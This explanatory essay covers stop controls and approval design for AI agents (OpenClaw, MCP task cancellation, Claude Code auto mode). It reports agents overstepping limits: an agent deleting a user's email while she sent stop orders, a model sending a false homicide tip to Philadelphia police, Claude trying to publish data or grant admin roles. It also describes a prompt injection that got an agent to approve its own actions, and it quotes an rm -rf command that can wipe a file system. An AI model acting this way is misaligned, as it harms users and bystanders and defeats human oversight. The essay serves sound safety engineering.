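| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6:00 pm | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 pm | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
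| 6:02 pm | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 pm | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The developers presumably had her case in mind, since the new list includes all three of her orders.

If Yue was using the default settings and the old list, OpenClaw held all four messages while the agent worked through her inbox, so the model didn't receive them during the run. That would be a failure of the interface. But her posts don't give her OpenClaw version or queue mode, and she might have chosen a mode that passed messages to the model during the run. In that case, the model received her orders and carried on, which would be a failure of corrigibility. The session's transcript could settle the question by showing when each message entered the conversation.

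Most accounts don't distinguish between ignoring a stop order and never receiving it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident entry with an AI-written summary, describes the agent as ignoring the director's commands, which it could have done only if it had received them.

The word "stop" on its own should have ended the run. Yue presumably didn't know that adding "OpenClaw" would turn the command into ordinary text, and few people would look up the exact wording during an emergency.

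Exact matching lets a user write "stop including newsletters in the summary" to correct the agent without ending its work. But the longer list still depends on guessing what people will type. By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* listed about 20 English phrases, each of which had to be the entire message, and "stop deleting my emails" wasn't one of them.

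### What steering can and can't halt

From version 2026.4.29, OpenClaw (2026) steers by default, which means that it passes a new message to the running agent without ending the run. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes the current choices. Yue's first message, the question about what the agent was doing, shows how they differ:

| Mode | What OpenClaw does with a message during a run | Effect of Yue's question |
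| --- | --- | --- |
| `followup` | Holds it and runs each message as a later turn | An answer after the run ends |
| `collect` | Holds it and combines compatible messages into one later turn | An answer after the run ends |
| `steer` | Gives it to the model at the next opportunity | The model reads it during the run and may reconsider |
| `interrupt` | Aborts the run, then starts on the new message | The run ends at 6:00 pm |

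The `interrupt` mode also existed in January. It would suit an agent that is deleting things, since an unnecessary stop would do little harm. It would be a nuisance during a long research task, because every passing question would end the work.

Steering is a clear improvement on holding messages, but it works only at certain points. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the agent handles a steering message like this:

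1. The model requests one or more tool calls. OpenClaw always launches the first one that can run, even if a message is already waiting.
2. If the calls run one after another, OpenClaw checks for messages before each later call. It lets a running call finish and skips those that haven't started.
3. If the calls run in parallel, OpenClaw launches them together and doesn't skip any.
4. OpenClaw adds the user's message after the results, and the model reads it before deciding what to do next.

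Skipped calls appear in the record with a note that they didn't run, so neither the model nor the user has to guess.

If an agent is deleting 20 customer records one at a time, and each deletion takes two seconds, a correction sent five seconds after the start arrives during the third deletion. OpenClaw's web interface has a "Send now" link under a waiting message, which interrupts a running tool if the tool supports that.

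| How the deletions run | Records deleted with ordinary steering | Records deleted if the user clicks "Send now" at second 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One call after another | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 20 parallel calls | 20 | 20 |
| One local script in the foreground | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| One command in the background | Up to 20 | "Send now" isn't available |

The parallel calls all finish by second 2, before the user writes anything. The foreground script takes 40 seconds, and an ordinary message waits until the script ends. With the background command, the model can read the correction quickly, but the deletions continue unless the model ends the command.

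A background command also keeps running if the user interrupts the agent while it is waiting for the command's output, because the interruption ends only the waiting. According to OpenClaw's instructions, the user can end the command itself by asking the agent to run a `process` command with the action `kill`. That order works only if the model reads it and acts on it, which is what failed or may have failed in Yue's case.

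OpenClaw warns that a stop request in ordinary language doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. Even if the app shows that the message was sent, the running agent may not have received it. The `/stop` command cancels work through a separate path that bypasses the model and reports the actual result.

The order in which a program stops things also matters. OpenClaw cancels queued messages first and then the active run. If it ended the active run first, the next queued message could start new work before the program cleared the queue.

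In a shared conversation, steering an agent and stopping it can require different permissions. By default, a colleague's message can join a run that someone else started and influence what the agent does with that person's permissions. But only an authorised user can cancel the run. This prevents people from ending each other's work, though a company may want to let any colleague pause an agent that is deleting files, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken instruction.

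### Cancelling a task through MCP

OpenClaw can halt some programs on its own machine, but when an agent calls an outside service, the host program often cannot halt the work directly and has to send the service a request to stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specifies how to do this in an optional extension to MCP. The extension lets a service, which MCP calls a server, run a call asynchronously. Suppose an agent asks a mailing service to send a notice to 5,000 customers:

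1. The host sends the request and indicates that it can handle tasks.
2. The server decides whether to send the notices and return an ordinary result, or to create a task. The host can't express a preference.
3. If the server creates a task, it returns an identifier and the status `working`. The host then asks for updates at intervals the server suggests, such as every five seconds.
4. The server can pause the task with the status `input_required`, for example to ask the user to confirm the list of recipients.
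5. The task ends as `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`.

Because the server controls the second step, a developer can't tell from the agent's request whether the work will run synchronously. The host can still refuse tasks, because it indicates support for them separately on each request and a server isn't allowed to create one without that indication. A host could therefore allow tasks for searches but leave the indication out for bulk mail. A server that can handle the mail job only as a task would then have to return an error.

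This isn't a complete safeguard, because a badly designed server could still start the mailing in the background and return an ordinary result that reads "mailing started".

If the user wants to stop the mailing, the host sends `tasks/cancel`. Cancellation in MCP is cooperative, meaning the server must acknowledge the order but can stop the work late or not at all. The task may stay at `working` for a while and then finish as `completed`, with all 5,000 notices sent.

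There are good reasons for this. A server moving money between two accounts shouldn't stop after taking it out of the first. Other servers pass jobs to an older system that has no way to cancel them, and MCP can't add one. A stricter rule might lead such servers not to support tasks.

The host can't tell in advance which servers will honour a cancellation, because the extension currently has no settings where a server could declare that it can stop a mailing within two seconds, or that it can't stop one at all. A user may let a risky job start believing that the cancel button works, and find out that it doesn't only when they press it.

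The protocol also makes it easy for an interface to mislead the user. The host may delete all its data about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, without checking whether the task stopped. If it then displays "Cancelled", the user may believe the task has stopped when the host has only sent a request. Displaying "Stop requested" and checking the task's status until it ends would be more accurate.

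A final status of `cancelled` doesn't show how many notices went out. A completed task must include a result, but a cancelled one has only an optional message where the server could report the number. If the server leaves it empty, the user knows only that the mailing stopped before the end. The server may also set an expiry time on the task and delete its record afterwards, so a user who checks too late may not learn even that.

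The protocol's introduction to the extension, also called *Tasks*, recommends tasks for bulk imports, mass updates and other batch work. Being able to stop these jobs partway is useful, but they are also the jobs in which the user most needs to know where the work stopped.

### Cancelling background work at OpenAI and in Claude Code

OpenAI lets developers cancel a background request to a model, but not an ordinary one. In the example in OpenAI's *Cancel a response*, the API returns the status `cancelled` and the part of a poem the model had written, so the developer can see where the model stopped.

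A stop order sent to OpenAI cancels the model's response. If the model has already asked the developer's program to send an email, cancelling the response doesn't stop the program from sending it. The developer has to stop the program separately.

A cancelled status may also be wrong. In *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, Jha (2025) describes cancelling a long background request on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service within a second of starting it. The status changed to `cancelled`, but a few minutes later it was `completed` and the full response was available. A volunteer moderator on Microsoft's forum called cancellation "best effort" and advised developers to keep their own record and discard results that arrive after they cancel.

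This is one user's report from July 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the service since. The advice is reasonable for a response that contains only text, because an unwanted poem does no harm. If the response uses tools that change something, discarding the result would hide the evidence of the change. The MCP specification doesn't allow a `cancelled` task to become `completed`, so a server that follows it wouldn't produce this contradiction.

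Claude Code has several stop controls, which stop different kinds of work. Esc stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. The user can end every background subagent in the session by pressing Ctrl+X and then Ctrl+K, and repeating this within three seconds to confirm. Background shell commands are handled separately, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code cleans them up when it exits.

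A single shortcut that stops all subagents helps when 20 of them are running, because stopping them one at a time could take minutes. The confirmation adds about a second and protects against ending hours of work by accident. But a user who presses Esc, sees the main conversation stop and walks away may leave the subagents running.

Claude Code also has a command for questions such as Yue's first message. A user who types `/btw` followed by a question gets an answer drawn from the conversation while the main work continues. This could help the user understand sooner what the agent is doing, but because the work continues, someone worried about deletions should stop the agent first and ask afterwards.

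| Order | What it ends | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering message in OpenClaw | Later calls in a sequence | The running call, a parallel batch, background commands |
| `/stop` in OpenClaw | The current run, its waiting messages and its subagents | Background commands, which need a separate order |
| `tasks/cancel` in MCP | Whatever the server agrees to end | Possibly the whole job |
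| Cancelling a background response at OpenAI | The model's response | Work in the developer's own program |
| Esc in Claude Code | The current response or tool call | Background subagents and commands |
| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K in Claude Code | All background subagents in the session | Other sessions, jobs on other companies' servers |

### What a working stop needs

A stop order should go to the host program through a channel that the model doesn't interpret. A button is better than a phrase because the user can't misspell it and the program can't process it as conversation. The button also has to be available wherever the user can give the agent work. Yue could start a job from her phone but had to reach another machine to end it.

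If a chat app doesn't allow a permanent button, the host could pause before the next call whenever the user sends any message during a destructive job, and ask whether to stop, continue or change the instructions. This would have caught all four of Yue's messages if the pause also applied inside the agent's loop. It would sometimes interrupt a job unnecessarily, but a short pause in deleting old mail does no harm.

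The order then has to reach everything the agent started. To make this possible, the host needs a list of every local process, subagent, scheduled task and remote job, with the identifier it needs to stop each one. When the user presses stop, the host should do the following in order:

1. refuse new tool calls, including those from subagents;
2. clear the queue of waiting work;
3. end local processes, together with any processes they have started;
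4. send cancellation orders to remote services and keep checking their status.

Killing the processes on the Mac mini probably worked for Yue because the commands that moved her mail were running there. If the agent had handed the whole job to a remote service, killing those processes would have stopped the agent while the service kept deleting mail. It might also have erased the only record of the job's identifier. A host should therefore store job identifiers where they survive a crash, as the MCP specification recommends.

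If a remote service ignores cancellation, the host can sometimes withdraw the credential the service is using. This prevents further actions only if the service checks the credential before each one. Otherwise, a developer should treat the job as impossible to stop once it starts, and let a person decide beforehand whether to start it.

After a stop, the user needs to know what has already happened. For the 200 database deletions, a useful report would be "83 deleted, 116 not started, 1 unknown". The host sent a deletion request for the unknown record but received no answer, so it should look that record up in the database before anyone resumes the job.

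The host should build this report from its own log and from the affected systems. A model that has lost part of the conversation can't reliably describe it, and a stopped model may not have received the results of its last calls. The report also lets the user decide whether to undo anything.

Developers need to test the stop regularly under realistic conditions. A test on a small inbox wouldn't have triggered compaction, and a test with one slow tool call wouldn't reveal that a parallel batch runs to the end. Developers should press stop from a phone, during a batch, and while subagents and a remote job are running, then count the actions that follow.

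A few successful tests don't prove much. If a stop works in all *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If a stop order halts work already under way in all 20 of 20 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 5% after 60 tests without a failure and to 1% after 300. An automated test can issue 300 stop orders overnight, but the result covers only the situations the test includes.

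The tests also have to be repeated after updates, because a product's stop behaviour can change without the user noticing. In January 2026, sending OpenClaw the word "wait" ended a run. By September, "wait" was no longer on its list of stop phrases, so someone who still uses it to stop the agent may now be steering it instead.

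## Which actions should run synchronously and in view

The most cautious way to handle an action such as sending an email, deleting a folder or paying a bill is synchronous approval, in which the agent proposes one action and waits until a person has seen the details and answered. It is also the slowest way, and people get worse at reviewing actions the more often they have to do it, so developers should save it for the actions where it helps most.

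Running calls one at a time lets the user interrupt only if they also see each action before it runs. If an agent makes 200 deletions in sequence with nobody watching, the model can react to a warning but the user can't.

### Six questions about an action

These questions help to sort actions by how much harm they could do:

1. Can anyone reverse it, and at what cost? Restoring a file from a backup may take a minute, while cancelling a flight may cost £40.
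2. How long is it until the harm is final? If the answer is "no time at all", a person can only help beforehand.
3. How many people or records does it affect? The count should cover the whole task, because one email may be the first of 5,000.
4. Does it disclose anything outside the user's control? Nobody can make a stranger forget a medical history.
5. Does it change permissions, or the settings that let people oversee the agent? A mistake here makes every later mistake harder to stop.
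6. Does it affect people who never agreed to it? They have no stop button, and the user may not notice or care much about their losses.

Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked three actions inside Anthropic that show why a single question isn't enough. In the first, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the second, it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed other running training jobs. In the third, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control. An administrator could reverse that grant in seconds, so a rule based only on reversibility would have allowed it.

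The fifth question matters even when the agent has no plan of its own to escape oversight, because an approval button protects nobody if the agent can be tricked into pressing it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Microsoft researchers turned off their web agent's protections. Hostile text on a web page got the agent to log into its own control interface and approve its own actions.

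*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list of reasons to interrupt an agent. It includes the action's reversibility and scope, and adds its cost, the agent's confidence in its reading of the request, and whether the agent has done this before in the same setting. The six questions are about how bad a mistake would be, but a developer also needs to consider how likely one is, which confidence and novelty help estimate. Confidence is the less reliable of the two, since an agent can be confident and wrong.

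### Rules that existing agents already apply

Claude Code has a short list of actions that no permission mode approves automatically, including the mode that skips nearly all other prompts. In September 2026, Anthropic listed six:

- tools for which somebody has written a rule to always ask;
- connected services that an organisation has set to ask, in sessions where that setting applies;
- tools that need an answer from the user, including outside tools whose developers have marked them this way;
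- commands that remove a critical folder, such as the user's home folder;
- certain messages between a user's separate sessions;
- reads outside the working folders, if a setting restricts them.

Most of these checks apply only because someone requested them beforehand. Payments, emails and publication aren't on the list, so a user who wants to personally approve every payment has to write a rule requiring it.

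The list isn't completely fixed either. Since version 2.1.311, a user who bypasses permissions can also turn off the prompt for removing critical folders with the setting `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores this setting when it appears in a settings file, so a downloaded project can't switch the prompt off that way.

The third item lets a tool's developer require a person to answer. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues for something similar on websites, because a bank needs different approvals from a news page and each site's owners know more about its risks than an agent's developer does. But an online shop has little reason to slow down its own "buy" button, so sites should be able to add approval steps, not remove them.

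Auto mode's hard denials, such as the one on sending code or secrets outside the company, are stricter than requiring approval, and administrators can add more. A hard denial is reasonable for disclosure, which nobody can undo, as long as a user with a legitimate reason can share the material another way.

On the Claude API, the `allowed_callers` field for tools that operate a computer or a browser accepts only `direct`, so the model has to request each click itself instead of writing a script that clicks in a loop. Scripts also can't call tools from an MCP connector. Anthropic gives no reason for either restriction. Requiring the model to request each click doesn't ensure that a person is watching, because the host program can still carry out every click without asking anyone.

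Magentic-UI's "action guards" come closest to a general rule. The developer labels each type of action in advance:

| Label | Example | What the host does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a second model decide whether to ask |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Runs it |

The middle label is necessary because a click can open a menu or buy a car. The second model considers safety, privacy, how hard the action would be to undo, and its effects on other people. It is instructed to ask the user when unsure.

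Mozannar and colleagues report that six of the twelve people who tried the system thought they didn't need to approve adding items to a shopping basket, because the risk seemed low. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary, so any fixed rule for approvals will annoy some users.

Consumer agents had few confirmations of this kind in 2025. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested nine agents, including Manus and ChatGPT agent, and found that most ran a task from start to finish. Some paused to let the user take control, but only when they couldn't continue, for example without a password or payment details. A pause for payment details also lets the user approve the purchase, but only by accident, and it no longer happens once the user has saved a card.

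### When a prompt is worth the pause

A simple test can decide whether to show an approval prompt:

*chance of error × loss if it happens × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the pause*

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the mistake would cost $5,000. The expected loss is $50 a call. Suppose also that the pause costs $5, for five minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, including the time to get back to other work.

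In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A prompt that costs $5 is worth showing at the 17% rate, where it saves $8.50 on average, but not at the 5% rate, where it saves $2.50. It breaks even when people catch 10% of dangerous commands.

So the same prompt for the same action can be worthwhile in the morning but not by the afternoon. Every unnecessary prompt takes up the user's time and may also make the important ones less valuable. In a session with ten actions like the one above and 90 harmless ones, asking only about the ten saves $85 and costs $50 of the user's time. If the agent asks about all 100 and the important ones come last, the prompts save only $25 and cost $500. The 90 extra prompts waste $450 of the user's time and reduce the savings by $60.

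This assumes that repetition caused the drop in attention. Even if it didn't, the 90 prompts would still have cost $450 and caught nothing.

A prompt is worth less when an automated reviewer also checks commands, because the person then helps only by catching mistakes the reviewer misses. In the same experiment, the testers refused 6 of the 1,053 commands that auto mode would have allowed. If each refused command had an expected loss of $50, each prompt added to auto mode would have saved about 28 cents. For a prompt to save $5, the expected loss would have to be roughly $880 per refused command, such as a 1% chance of losing $88,000.

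But those commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for an automated reviewer to catch. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, Ji and colleagues found that auto mode's classifier missed about 70% of the dangerous actions it checked. At that rate, $35 of the $50 would remain at risk, and a person who catches 17% of the remainder would save about $6. The prompt would then be barely worthwhile, provided the person's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. It seems best to ask people about actions whose danger depends on information they have and the automated reviewer lacks.

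A developer can also make the pause more worthwhile by writing a better prompt. If a clear prompt takes 30 seconds and the user gets back to work immediately, the pause costs 50 cents, and even a 5% chance of catching the mistake justifies it. If the prompt shows the consequences well enough that people catch half the mistakes, it saves $25.

The test leaves out good actions that people refuse by mistake, which developers should count against asking. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million. A small company wouldn't survive the second loss, so its agent should ask more often than the average loss alone would justify. The loss also has to include harm to other people, such as a false accusation against a stranger, even when the user loses no money.

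### How often to check a long task

The prompt test applies to one action at a time. Zhou and colleagues address the related question of how often a user should check a task whose steps build on each other.

They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. The model adds up the time this takes. If the user last checked after step *i*, the expected time to finish when the next check comes after step *j* is the sum of:

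- the time to look at the result after step *j*;
- the chance that every step since *i* was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task;
- for each step that might contain the first error, the chance that it does, multiplied by the time to find the error, correct it, redo the steps up to *j* and finish the task.

A computer works backwards from the end of the task, calculates this total for every possible pair of checks, and picks the schedule with the lowest total. The schedule includes more checks when steps are less reliable and fewer when each check takes longer.

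For example, a shopping task might have eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. If the user also checks after step four, the agent redoes only four steps, which takes 80 seconds. If the error is in step eight, the extra check saves no time.

In an experiment with 48 people, the scheduled checks cut the average time for a task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Tasks with early errors took about 29% less time and those with errors in the middle took 2% less, but those with late errors took 4.5% longer. Users spent more time checking overall but 38% less on each check, because they had only the latest steps to consider. Thirty-nine participants preferred scheduled checks to a single check at the end.

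The agent in this experiment got each shopping step right 87.5% of the time, so it would get all eight right in only about a third of attempts. Agents have improved a great deal since. If each step were 99% reliable, 92% of attempts would succeed, and the same model would schedule fewer checks.

The model also assumes that a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it. Six of the seven tasks each participant saw contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. Someone who encounters one error a month will probably miss a larger share of them.

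Most importantly, the model includes only time. In the model, an email to the wrong person is no worse than a wrong item in a basket, because the agent can supposedly redo either in 20 seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. A developer could use the schedule to save time on ordinary steps and separately require approval for the few that nobody can undo.

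### A treatment for each kind of action

This table applies the six questions and the prompt test to common kinds of action. It is a starting point, and a hospital or bank would need to be stricter in several rows.

| Action | Usual treatment | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Free running | Automated review for passwords, medical records and other people's private files |
| Local edits | Free running, with earlier versions saved | Synchronous approval for files that control the agent's own permissions |
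| Deletion | Veto window of several days, in the service that holds the data | Synchronous approval if nobody could restore the data |
| Outside messages | Veto window, if the user is present and knows the recipient | Synchronous approval for strangers, bulk mail, public bodies and unattended runs |
| Payments | Synchronous approval | Veto window for regular bills to known payees, within a daily limit |
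| Publication | Synchronous approval | Automated review for small corrections to a public page |
| Permission changes | Synchronous approval, through a control the agent can't operate | Free running when the agent gives up a permission it no longer needs |
| Physical actions | Synchronous approval, with a stop control nearby | Free running for an emergency stop, where stopping is safe |

Reading is usually harmless, but a request for a web page can leak a customer's details if the agent puts them in the address. Local edits have a similar exception, because some files run automatically. A line added to `.bashrc` can run when the user opens a terminal. Claude Code keeps a list of such "protected paths", and an ordinary rule that allows edits doesn't cover them.

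An action can weaken someone's control over an agent without looking like a permission change. For example, Anthropic says auto mode's default rules block Claude from approving its own proposed change to a program, switching off automatic checks, typing into the window that runs Claude Code, or starting another agent that works without approval or a sandbox.

Physical actions are uncommon so far. In its usage study, Anthropic found a group of tool calls that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Their average risk score was 4.8 out of 10, one of the highest in the study, though some of the calls may have been simulations. A laboratory fire can't be undone by restoring a backup, and it could hurt people nearby who didn't agree to the experiment.

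Supporters of the consent and exception approaches would agree on most of the table but disagree about messages and payments. Suppose an agent answers 300 customer emails a day, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that costs $20. The expected loss is 20 cents per email, so a reviewer who catches 17% of the mistakes saves about 3 cents per email. Even if an approval prompt costs only 50 cents, that is far more than it saves, and 300 prompts would take two and a half hours. The exception approach is better here, but it is worse when the user is away, because nobody can use the veto window.

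Supporters of automated review would send most of these actions to a second model and ask a person only about those it blocks. Anthropic describes auto mode as blocking anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, which includes many of the same actions. But under auto mode, a payment the reviewing model classifies as authorised goes out without anyone seeing the amount. People who want services to delay or undo actions would object to the table because an approval prompt in the host program doesn't stop somebody with a stolen token. They would also want the bank to hold the payment.

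### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A mistake by one of Anthropic's models is a useful test of the row for outside messages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, which the model filled in and sent.

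The tip offered possible information and mentioned "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

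The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The list of forbidden actions failed because it named particular kinds of action, and submitting a form wasn't one of them. A rule about email would have missed it too. Developers should define an outside message by its effect, as any action that conveys words to a person or organisation outside the task. Magentic-UI's second model would probably have stopped the form submission, because its instructions list submitting a form as an example of an action that needs approval.

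Even a 48-hour veto window would not have stopped the tip, because this was an automated test and nobody noticed the tip for weeks. With synchronous approval, the request would have gone unanswered and the police would have received nothing. This is why the table requires approval for messages from unattended runs.

Applying the six questions also gives a clearer answer than considering the user's own interests would. The tip did almost no harm to Anthropic when the model sent it. It could have harmed people who had not agreed to take part in a test: the victim's family, anyone the police questioned because of it, and detectives, who would have had less time for real leads.

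Approval wouldn't have been the best solution for this job. An agent that visits random pages might ask for approval hundreds of times a day, and the right answer would always be no, because nobody wanted any of the messages. The host could have blocked every submission or used copies of the pages. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

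*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case Anthropic disclosed at the same time, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If a task has to stop at a certain point, the host program should enforce the stop, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to stop.

### Harmless calls that add up

A rule applied to each call separately can miss harm that builds up over several calls. Suppose the charity's agent needs approval for any payment over £5,000. A fraudulent supplier sends ten invoices for £4,900 each. The agent pays them all without asking because each is under the limit, and the charity loses £49,000.

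The host can prevent this by keeping a running total. With a daily limit of £10,000, the first two £4,900 payments go through and the third needs approval. The approval prompt should show all three, since a single £4,900 invoice looks ordinary by itself.

The same method works for other actions. An agent in a clinic might look up one patient's record without asking but need approval for the fiftieth in an hour. The total has to cover all of the user's agents. If 20 subagents each have their own limit of £10,000, their combined limit is £200,000. The total also has to be stored outside the conversation, because a model could lose it when the host shortens the text.

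Totals miss some risks because separate facts can reveal more together than apart. An agent might give one company a customer's postcode and later the same customer's date of birth. Each disclosure is small, but together they may identify the customer. For information like this, it is safer to limit which recipients the agent can contact.

### One command that hides many actions

A single shell command can contain a whole program, so a host that sorts commands by their first word will make mistakes. Claude Code looks for removals of critical folders inside nested commands and short scripts. Anthropic gives an example that appears to search for temporary folders and empty them:

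`find . -name '*.tmp' -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;`

The `$1` should stand for each folder the search finds. But because the script is in double quotes, the first shell fills in `$1` before the search runs, when it is normally empty. The command then tries to delete everything from the top of the file system, once for every match. With single quotes, it would empty only the folders it found. Few users would spot the difference between the two kinds of quotes in an approval prompt.

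Claude Code treats this command as a critical removal. It also won't automatically approve a command when it can't work out how the shell would interpret it. But the check covers only `rm` and `rmdir`, and Anthropic warns that it can miss some of those commands and that other commands can delete the same folders.

Posting a comment can start a large action. On some projects, the comment "atlantis apply" triggers a program that changes the company's servers. Auto mode blocks such comments by default, even though they look like ordinary messages.

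A host should therefore treat a command according to the most serious action it contains. If the host can't determine what that is, it can have the agent split the command into parts or replace each variable with the actual path, so that the user has something to check. Auto mode, for example, blocks some forced deletions until Claude writes out the folder's real name or the user names the exact path.

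### When waiting does harm

Requiring approval is safe only if nothing serious will happen during the wait, which isn't true in a fire or a break-in. Suppose a shop's agent detects what looks like an attacker copying customer records at 100 a minute. The agent needs approval to disconnect the server, and the owner will take ten minutes to answer.

If the attack is real, waiting exposes another 1,000 customers, which costs $10,000 at $10 each. If the alarm is false, disconnecting the server for ten minutes costs the shop $500 in lost sales. When one alarm in five is real, acting immediately costs an average of $400 and waiting costs $2,000, so the agent should act. Waiting is cheaper only when fewer than about one alarm in 21 is real.

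Disconnecting the server immediately makes sense because the owner can reconnect it. Wiping it instead could destroy the business over a false alarm, and would erase the evidence if the attack was real. So an agent can disconnect a machine, lock an account or withdraw a password first and ask afterwards, but it should get approval before it deletes anything or gives anybody new access.

The owner should choose these emergency actions in advance and keep the list short. Otherwise an agent could describe almost anything as urgent, and an attacker could set off false alarms to make it shut down the shop. The agent also has to reach somebody quickly after it acts, so it should phone rather than email. If it disconnects the server at midnight because of a false alarm and the owner sees the email at eight, the shop loses $24,000 instead of $500.
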